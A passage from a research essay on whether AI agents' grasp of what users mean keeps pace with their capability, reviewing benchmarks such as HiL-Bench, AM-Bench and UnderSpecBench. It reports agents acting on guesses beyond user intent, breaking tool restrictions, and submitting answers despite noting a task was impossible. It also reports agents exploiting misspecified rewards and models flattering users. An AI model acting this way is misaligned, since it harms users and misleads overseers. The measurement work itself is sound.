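All three predict the same behaviour, so no further observation can distinguish them. The same ambiguity arises for any behaviour and any set of wants, because the observer can always suppose a planner that ignores the wants and produces the behaviour anyway. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

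Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The three explanations above are about as short as any can be, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible account of a person also produces an opposite account that is only a few symbols longer. A realistic account is probably longer than the three above, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer but do not prove it, and their results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

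People work out each other's wishes every day, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to err. A language model may well absorb similar assumptions from text in which people explain and excuse one another's behaviour. The theorem therefore leaves open whether intent inference must fall behind, but it shows why more data of the same kind may not help. For example, a million more clicks on "undo" won't reveal whether an agent's edits were bad or users misunderstood them. Asking users is better, but their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that just changing the order of questions can change what people say they value.

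### Inferring and obeying

An assistant could avoid much of this difficulty by doing what it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows each order literally with one that tries to infer the person's underlying preferences. If the person isn't perfectly rational, the robot that infers preferences can always do better.

Suppose, for example, that a user choosing between two options always wants the same one but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. An obedient machine is right 80% of the time. A machine that follows the majority of the last three orders is right about 90% of the time, because it overrides some of the mistaken orders.

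But this depends on having the right model of the user. If the user wants one option on weekdays and the other at weekends, and the machine doesn't track the day, it will override correct orders. Milli and colleagues study cases like this, where the robot is wrong about which features the person cares about or how rational the person is. They suggest that a robot should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. Better inference is therefore more useful when the agent can also tell that its model of the user is wrong.

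### Stronger optimisers and imperfect goals

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents of varying capability on slightly wrong goals in simulated environments. In one environment, the agents controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. More capable agents learned to stop cars on the ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left the waiting cars stuck. In several cases, more capable agents scored higher on the stated goal but did worse on the intended one, and sometimes the change was sudden.

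In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, its score from the large reward model first rose and then fell, as the language model learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes. Larger imitations were harder to exploit and led to a higher peak score. Larger language models did not exploit the imitation noticeably more than smaller ones did, so greater capability in the model being optimised did no clear harm.

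Both experiments fixed the goal in advance and gave the optimiser no way to ask what its designers had meant. Modern assistants get their instructions in ordinary language, and a year after his post, Barnett observed that they rarely follow them as literally as the systems in the older thought experiments. Training goals are still imperfect, though. For example, training against tests as weak as some in SWE-Bench Pro would reward incomplete fixes. The Goodfire essay expects such problems to get worse as training relies more on long, open-ended tasks, because developers will find it harder to predict which behaviour will score best. Better judges should help, and a commenter on Barnett's post gave one reason to expect them: developers build the reward model from a trained language model, so it starts with all of that model's knowledge.

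### What each argument predicts

Before looking at any data, a forecaster should expect interpretation to improve roughly in step with capability, and elicitation to lag unless developers train for it specifically. There are three reasons to expect a widening gap between capability and intent inference: training rewards what programs can check, mistakes about intent stay hidden, and people hand over vaguer jobs. The measured gap could also widen without any weakness in interpretation, because there is a limit to what a model can guess and because models may know what is meant but not act on it.

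| Argument | Expected effect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text teaches intent | Interpretation keeps up | Larger models do no better on requests that the files or the conversation make clear |
| Judging is easier than doing | Interpretation keeps up | Models can produce what a user wants when told, but can't pick it out from several finished results when the context makes the aim clear |
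| Developers profit from models that do what users mean | The gap holds steady or narrows | Over several generations, execution errors fall and users correct misunderstandings as often as before |
| Training rewards what a program can check | The gap widens | Intent inference gains as much in log-odds as capability in models with no special training on unclear requests |
| Mistakes of intent stay hidden | The gap widens | Agents discover misread requests without the user's help as often as they discover faulty code |
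| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | No clear effect on intent inference | No score on a test of intent inference |
| A model may know and not act | The measured gap widens, but because of willingness | When models act on the wrong aim, their separate guesses about what the user wants are wrong too |
| People hand over larger, vaguer jobs | The gap widens in use but not on a fixed test | People write fuller instructions for larger jobs, so the number of open decisions stays the same |
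| Guessing has a limit | The gap widens where agents can't ask | The gap keeps widening on requests whose meaning the evidence settles |

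## How much performance falls when a request leaves things out

Several teams measured the intent gap in 2025 and 2026 by removing information from tasks that models could already do. All of them found that performance falls, often by more than half, but the size of the drop depends a good deal on how they built the test.

### Building the test

Pu and colleagues first checked that models could do the original tasks, because otherwise a failure on the reduced version might have nothing to do with the missing information. They drew tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires using several software tools, and kept only those that each of three models had solved at least once in three attempts.

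This check slightly inflates the gap, because a model sometimes solves a task by luck and would fail it the next time. On MCP-Atlas, the three screening models have a full-information score of 100%, because only tasks they had solved were included. On SWE-Bench Pro, the screening models score 88%, 93% and 96% on tasks that all of them had solved before, presumably because Pu and colleagues reran the tasks. Lucky first passes could therefore account for several points of a measured gap.

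Next, a language model splits each request into separate pieces of information. It estimates how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranks the pieces for removal by

criticality × (1 − guessability).

Pu and colleagues can then delete a piece or replace it with vague wording such as "the file". Vague wording can do more harm than deletion because agents often assume they know which file the user means, whereas obviously missing information may prompt them to ask.

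Finally, they run agents several times on each reduced task and sort the tasks by the results. A task is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed but they end in different ways, and "benign" if agents reliably work out what is missing. The MCP-Atlas set has 50 outcome-critical tasks, 30 divergent ones and 20 benign ones, a mix they chose. The average intent gap depends on that mix. It would be almost zero if all the tasks were benign and huge if all were outcome-critical, so it doesn't show how often everyday requests cause trouble.

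A large intent gap shows that the model needed information the request no longer contained and failed to get it elsewhere. The model may have missed a clue in the files, asked no questions, or asked the wrong one. It may also have faced a choice that nobody could have made correctly without asking. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to know what the researchers removed and whether anyone would have answered a question.

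If agents can ask questions, the researchers also need a way to penalise over-asking, or the best strategy would be to ask about everything. Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in the score by the number of questions. Trinh and colleagues built a separate score for the questions.

### HiL-Bench and the decision to ask

Trinh and colleagues took 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions by writing database queries. Human experts added three to five "blockers" to each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap or conflict that keeps the agent from finishing correctly until someone resolves it. About 42% are missing details, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in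 northern California that names southern ones.

An agent can discover many blockers only after it has started work, so it can't handle this benchmark by asking all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

HiL-Bench tests each model on the blocked task with no way to ask questions, on the task with every blocker resolved in advance, and on the blocked task with a tool for asking questions. Scores in the first condition are close to zero by design, so the benchmark measures how well models ask for missing information and hardly measures how well they infer it.

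A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers the questions. It compares each one with a list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It is stricter than most colleagues would be, because a question that covers two blockers gets at most one answer and a very broad question gets none. It also rejected about 9% of the questions that human labelers considered relevant.

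The score for questions, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall, *R*, is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that asked only the four useful questions would score about 89%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high score just by asking many questions.

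The table gives the results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. (The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for the best scores.)

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
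| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The intent gaps range from 51 to 81 points, and the models fell short in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although these tasks had four blockers on average. Gemini asked more than six, but only about a third were relevant. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that a task was impossible as stated, then submitted an answer anyway. In one case, GPT-5.4 had information that the database had no "economic_resilience" column but still built its query on it.

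Part of the gap comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent resolves each blocker 61% of the time, independently, and makes no other mistakes. It will resolve all four blockers in about 14% of attempts, so it has about a 36% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks, where its recall was 61%. If the agent resolved 90% of blockers instead, its chance of passing within three attempts would be about 96%. An agent that is mediocre at asking can therefore have a very low pass rate, and a moderate improvement in asking can raise it sharply.

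Scores have since risen a lot. In early December 2026, the online leaderboard for the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues put Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% over both kinds of task. The best new models therefore do about as well when they have to ask for missing information as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it had all the information, which was about 80% on average.

The leaderboard has no full-information scores for the new models, so their intent gaps are unknown. It also lists Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, while the figures in the paper average about 24%. This suggests that the test changed, so comparisons within the leaderboard are safer than comparisons with the paper. Useless questions don't lower the pass rate, so some of the rise could come from models asking more questions.

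### AM-Bench, where nobody answers

AM-Bench, published by Huang and colleagues in October 2026, consists of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask questions but never got a reply.

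| Version of the request | Finished the task | Obeyed restrictions | Success (both) | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
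| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

An agent that sensibly stops to ask a question gets no reply, and its run counts as a failure, which seems unfair. The last column is an estimate of how success rates would change if questions were answered. For every run in which the agent asked something, Huang and colleagues substituted the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This is generous because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. Even so, no condition rises above 37%. When the goal is missing, the lack of replies accounts for about 24 of the 64 points lost, by this estimate. Agents might have asked more often if they had been told that someone would answer, as agents in HiL-Bench are.

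The success rate alone understates how poorly agents handled requests with no goal. They should have asked what the goal was, but they did so in less than a third of runs.

The missing-context tasks are closer to a test of interpretation, because agents can look for the right source. The agents did search, and runs with ambiguous context used about 69% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than runs with complete requests. Most runs with ambiguous context still failed, usually because the agent obeyed the restrictions but didn't finish the task.

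The 0% in the last row should be read differently because the scoring still applies a ban that the incomplete request omits. Huang and colleagues also changed the descriptions of the forbidden tools. In the scheduling task, the complete version includes a warning that one tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed, while the reduced version describes it as a way to get "the complete validation packet for this task". Using the tool is a reasonable inference from that description. The 98.7% compliance with complete requests shows that these models follow bans when the request includes them. Without the last row, average success on incomplete requests is about 24%, which still leaves an intent gap of about 53 points.

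The ambiguous version of the ban is a fairer test. In the scheduling task, the request still forbids retrieving anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions make the protected material sound relevant to the final submission. A cautious person might check before retrieving it, but across tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and broke the restrictions in more than half.

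Incomplete requests also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success on complete requests, at about 84% and 82%, but the lowest of the five models on the six incomplete versions, where they averaged 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only half a point behind Luna on complete requests and came first on incomplete ones, with 24.8%. GLM-5.3 trailed both GPT models by more than 13 points on complete requests but beat them on incomplete ones, with 23.7%. The order of the models stays the same in the estimate with answers, so the missing replies don't explain the reversal.

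How often an agent asks questions depends even more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the incomplete requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked a question in 47% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3% of runs in another called OpenClaw. NullClaw is the outlier, and the other three harnesses have similar averages. Success rates also varied, with Luna succeeding on 22.7% of incomplete requests in OpenAI's Codex harness but 4.9% in one called NanoBot. Comparisons of old and new models should therefore use the same harness, because a harness update could otherwise be mistaken for better intent inference.

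### Acting on a guess

When an agent fails to ask for clarification, it often acts anyway. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using DevOps work (building, releasing and running software systems). Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of operation, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or silencing an alert. Each is based on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

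Each request had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208, which varied in three ways: how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the object to act on (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The computer environment and the correct action stayed the same across those versions, so any difference in behaviour between them must come from the wording or from chance.

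Performance fell most when the request was vague about which object to act on. When the request named the object uniquely, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Making the action vague lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Several objects fit the vaguest descriptions, so nobody could have reliably chosen the right one. The agents' mistake was to act at all, which they still did in about 60% of these runs, compared with 71% when the object was clear.

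The stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% of runs where it could have spread through a shared or live system. Under the rule that an agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, they should have asked more often when the possible loss *L* was larger. A model can be good at estimating what the user meant and still misjudge when its estimate is good enough to act on.

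These numbers may overstate the danger with current models and ordinary settings. Ji and colleagues turned off human approval of each action and used fairly small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. Their main finding is that agents went beyond what the user intended in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the share was 27% to 46%.

Here too, the harness changed how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by providing a ready-made tool for it, though they didn't test this.

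### How much asking recovers

Agents can recover some of the lost performance by asking questions, if someone answers them. On MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 100% to 47% when they removed information, then rose to 78% when it could ask a user simulator questions. Asking raised the other four models' scores by 21 to 32 points, but none of them returned to its full-information score.

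On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model depended on whether models could ask questions. Without questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 79%, and GPT-5.2 scored 69%. When they could ask the simulator, Sonnet did so in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and reached 91%, slightly above its 88% on the complete tasks. A test that didn't allow questions would therefore have misled a forecaster who cares about agents that work alongside people.

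GPT-5.2 didn't always use questions efficiently, however. On MCP-Atlas, it asked more than twice as many as Sonnet for the same 32-point gain.

A sentence or two in the agent's instructions can change how many questions it asks and how much progress it makes. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions instead of 186, and its gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 23.3 points to 16.7. When they said that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, so the 80 extra questions added only 2.3 points. The withheld-information score therefore depends partly on what researchers tell the agent about its user, and two tests can disagree for that reason alone.

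Other studies found an effect in the same direction. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks and reported that performance improved by up to 74% when models could interact with a user. This is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 20% to 35%, so it can't be compared directly with a gap in percentage points. The models tested are also old by now.

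*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better on professional work when the task came with more context. Context can help a model do the task as well as understand what the user wants. For example, a note explaining where the sales figures are saves the agent a search that it might have got wrong. Some of the improvement in a test like this therefore comes from better execution, and the same is true of the missing-context tasks in AM-Bench.

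*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. In a typical task, the user wants to return a shirt and buy a larger one. The agent may find that the user bought several shirts, that the larger size is out of stock, or that the price has gone up and the user wanted to approve any increase. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded at 48.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 41.8%, but at 78.1% when it had the user's private knowledge from the start.

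That 36-point gap reflects failures to follow instructions as well as failures to infer intent. If a user has said to check before paying a higher price, an agent that buys the shirt without checking has failed to follow a clear instruction. The out-of-stock shirt is a better example of elicitation, because the agent has to discover that the plan won't work and then find out the user's second choice. Tasks that combined two or three such problems were harder still, and the best agent completed only 35.7% of them.

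In every test that lets the agent ask questions, the user is a program with a short list of facts. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated user a set of questions and answers and had it deflect anything else with replies such as "Please decide it yourself". This makes the test repeatable and lets the researchers check which gaps the agent found. But a real customer might misread a question, or not know whether they would accept another size until they see it. They might also notice a mistake partway through and correct it without being asked. Some of these differences make the test easier than real life and others make it harder, so the intent gap measured with a simulator could be too large or too small.

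### Learning from what someone did before

An assistant that has worked with someone before can also use that history to fill in what a request leaves out. If a user who always looks up driving times asks "How long will it take to get there?", the assistant should probably give the driving time. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks of this kind on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map service.

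Shin and colleagues gave a language model ten invented personas, each with twelve preferences, and recorded it using websites in character. They then set new tasks that left the preferences out of the request, so an agent could succeed only by inferring the relevant preference from the recordings or by luck. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded at 7.7% of tasks without the recordings and 15.6% with them. When it was told the relevant preference, it succeeded at 82.9%.

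Unlike most of the other studies, this one checked whether people could infer what was missing. Two people looked at 60 of the recordings, without any description of the preferences, and identified the right preference 85.8% of the time on average. The low score therefore can't be explained by a lack of evidence in the recordings.

But Gemini was not responsible for the whole gap. The system picked out two past sessions by comparing screenshots with the request, and the right session was among them 72% of the time. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then summarised the user's preference from the screenshots, and Gemini received only this summary of the history. Gemini's behaviour fitted the user's preference in just 28% of runs. The system therefore lost most of the information after finding the right session, and a stronger model reading the history directly might have kept more of it.

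Shin and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-5, reconstruct each persona's preferences from all of its recordings, including the reasoning of the model that played the persona. GPT-5 recovered 52% of them. People did better with less information, though the comparison isn't exact because they judged one recording at a time. This is some of the better evidence that interpretation itself was weak, at least in a 2025 model.

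The history helped when it belonged to the right person. When Shin and colleagues replaced it with recordings of a persona with conflicting preferences, Gemini's success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history. Tasks that depended on two preferences had a success rate of 8.3%, compared with 22.9% for tasks that depended on one.

Even when Gemini's behaviour fitted the preference, it completed only 47% of the tasks. Shin and colleagues attribute this to errors in execution, because agents clicked on things that didn't respond, got stuck in loops or failed to stop when they had finished. But the same model completed 83% of tasks when it was told the preference outright. The language model that judged whether behaviour fitted the preference may therefore have been too lenient, and some of these failures may have been misunderstandings of the preference.

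## Whether intent inference is a separate ability from capability

If one underlying ability drives both capability and intent inference, whatever makes models better at carrying out tasks will also make them better at working out what people mean. Neither can then get far ahead of the other, so a forecaster needs only one trend. If they are separate abilities, each needs its own trend, and progress on coding benchmarks is a poor guide to progress on interpreting vague requests.

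Two abilities can share a cause and still improve at different speeds. Suppose a model's intent inference score were always 20 points plus 0.3 times its capability score. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, but a rise in capability from 50% to 90% would lift intent inference only from 35% to 47%. Because the relationship is fixed, a good forecast of capability would also give a good forecast of intent inference.

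### Signs of one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

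Researchers summarise patterns like this by finding the single weighted average of scores that best captures the differences between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for 12 benchmarks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. That average captured 79.4% of the variance (a standard measure of how much scores differ) among 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

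Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so even two unrelated abilities would correlate across models from different years. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%. That is still large, so models also differ in general strength for reasons other than their age.

Most of these benchmarks state the task in full, so they can't show whether intent inference belongs to the same general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives another reason why a strong general factor doesn't settle the forecast, which is that benchmark scores would look much the same in two different worlds. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities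 are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

The essay offers a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in the scores distinguishes Anthropic's models, which were unusually good at agent tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches what Anthropic had chosen to work on. In a contingent world, intent inference will keep up with capability only as long as developers keep working on it.

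### Does a new test measure anything new?

Research on AI safety offers a method for answering this question. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them into one capability score per model, using a weighted average like the one described above. Then they calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with the capability score probably measures little besides capability.

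| Test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| BBQ, complete questions | Answer a question about people when the text settles it | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid a stereotyped answer when the text doesn't settle it | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
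| Sycophancy | Avoid just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on knowledge tests tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of behavioural tendencies may not, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. If the distinction holds for intent inference, skill at interpreting requests should correlate with capability more closely than skill at deciding whether to ask for clarification, because interpretation depends more on knowledge.

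The two BBQ results are the closest the study comes to scoring models with full information and with information withheld. The scores correlate with capability only when the models have the necessary information. But BBQ tests social prejudice, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so this is only weak evidence about how current agents handle requests.

Ren and colleagues also show how much the choice of score matters. They tested calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96. These tests concern facts, not intent, but a withheld-information score similarly mixes intent inference with capability. A model must both understand the request and complete the work to score well, so the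 score will correlate with capability even if intent inference is a separate ability.

A similar, more recent study, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as staying honest under pressure and accepting correction. One factor captured 60.2% of the variance. Among the 19 models that also had a score on Epoch AI's capability index, the factor's correlation with capability was 0.72, so capability accounted for about 52% of the differences. Most of these behaviours concern willingness, not intent inference, and factors can be unstable when a study has more behaviours than models. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that the behaviours may correlate only because developers train for all of them in similar ways, as they would in a contingent world.

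### A hidden task and a decision to commit

Dai and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether intent inference is a separate ability from capability. They measure how well a model identifies a task without asking it to carry the task out. They describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. The assistant sees only the conversation. It can't see the task the user really wants, which stays fixed, or the user's current idea of that task, which becomes more definite as they talk. At each turn, up to a limit of 15, the assistant sends a message and decides whether to keep talking or commit to a task, which ends the conversation.

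The 15 candidate tasks that the assistant ranks after every turn resemble one another. For shopping, the 14 wrong candidates are other products from the same Amazon search. For professional tasks from GDPval and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, a language model wrote the wrong candidates by changing details of the real task. One command-line task is to train an image classifier for exactly 500 rounds, and some of the wrong candidates call for 1,000 or 2,000. Without seeing any conversation, a model ranked the right task first 3% of the time for professional tasks and 7% for command-line tasks.

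Commit accuracy is the share of conversations in which the right task is at the top of the list when the assistant commits. Commit rank gives partial credit. If the right task is in position *r*, the score is

1 − (*r* − 1) / 14,

so first place earns 1, fifth place about 0.71 and last place 0.

Each conversation opened at one of three levels of detail. The table gives the average commit accuracy of the 14 models.

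| Opening request | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| Moderate | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Concrete | 28% | 88% | 78% |

The low scores for professional and command-line work therefore come from very vague first messages, such as a raw complaint of ten words or fewer. Adding a few specifics to that message removes most of the difficulty. Shopping stays hard even then, probably because the candidates are real products that resemble one another.

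### How much capability explains

Dai and colleagues use shopping as a control, because the 14 models' capability scores there are so close together. With abstract requests, their commit accuracy still ranges from 8% to 54%, a spread that such small differences in capability can't easily explain. (Dai and colleagues also report that commit rank varied from 0.28 to 0.81, but by their own scoring formula the top value can't be above about 0.74.)

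The models' general strength doesn't explain the shopping results well, which weakens the possible objection that the test is too easy to reveal how much the models differ in general strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on both of the other kinds of task, found the right product only 14% of the time. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters did best, at 54%, while the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion managed 24%.

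Capability varies much more on the other two kinds of task, so Dai and colleagues could measure how much it explains there. The analysis works like this:

1. Each model gets two numbers for each kind of task: its average commit rank, and a capability score taken from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.
2. The next step is to see how much of the variation in commit rank goes along with capability. The answer is 43% for professional work and 50% for command-line work.
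3. Dai and colleagues attribute another 39% in each case to a component that is independent of capability. This leaves 18% and 11%, presumably noise.
4. If the independent component is a real trait, the same models should do well on all three kinds of task. Kendall's *W* measures this agreement. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and for three unrelated rankings it averages about 0.33. The models' rankings gave 0.62, and 0.58 after the effect of capability had been removed.

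A *W* of 0.58 for three rankings is equivalent to an average pairwise rank correlation of about 0.37. A model that is better than expected for its capability at identifying shopping tasks therefore tends to be better than expected at identifying command-line tasks too, but there are many exceptions.

Fourteen models are too few to estimate the percentages precisely. With a correlation of this size, a standard 95% interval for the share that capability explains runs from about 4% to 77% for professional work and from 8% to 81% for command-line work. When Dai and colleagues resampled their data, the independent component fell below zero in 5.5% of resamples for professional work and 1.7% for command-line work. Some of the models are also related, since five are Qwen models and three are from the GPT-5.4 family. Leaving out one family at a time kept the second *W* between 0.49 and 0.64, which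 is reassuring but doesn't make the remaining models independent of one another.

The test may also overstate how separate the two abilities are. Any error in the capability scores makes capability seem to explain less of intent inference than it does. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, so if the leaderboard tested some of them with more, part of the "independent" component reflects that difference. The results also depend on the simulated user. When Dai and colleagues removed the part of the simulator that makes the user's wishes develop gradually, models committed sooner and scored higher.

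A single round of tests gives good reason to think that a developer can build a model that is much better or worse at identifying tasks than its capability would suggest. It does not give good reason to think that the two abilities will diverge over time, because models could differ as much as they do here even if all developers improved both at the same pace and the average gap stayed constant.

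### Recognising a gap and asking about it

Some of the independent component seems to be disposition, meaning a model's habits about when to ask and when to act. The turn at which each model commits is far more consistent across kinds of task than its success is. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on all three kinds of task, while the smallest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-9B, took six to eight. The rank correlation in commit timing between any two kinds of task was at least 0.92.

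Committing early can make a strong model much less accurate. On professional work with concrete requests, GPT-5.4 identified the right task 69% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 93%. GPT-5.4 committed early even though the instructions told every model to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. Talking longer doesn't guarantee success, though, since Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest commit rank of all on abstract shopping requests. The questions have to be useful, which fits the same paper's finding that models guess much better from conversations that people conducted.

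Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

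The models were probably worse at recognising ambiguity than these figures suggest, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that called 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would catch 70% of the ambiguous ones. Asking was also less necessary than it would be for an agent about to delete files. A wrong answer about a film does little harm, and a reply that named all three actresses would need no question at all. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably real, since Claude Opus 4.6 showed something similar on HiL-Bench, but its size on factual questions is a poor guide to its size in agents.

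*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models decide when to ask for clarification in longer conversations. In each of its 6,120 dialogues, a simulated user makes an ambiguous request and then responds to a clarifying question in one of six ways, such as supplying the missing detail, staying vague or refusing to say more. The model must then decide whether to answer or ask again. The table shows how often six of the ten models made the right choice.

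| Model | User supplies the detail (should answer) | User stays vague (should ask) | Average over all six kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.8% | 67.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 72.1% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 55.9% | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 85.0% | 72.1% |
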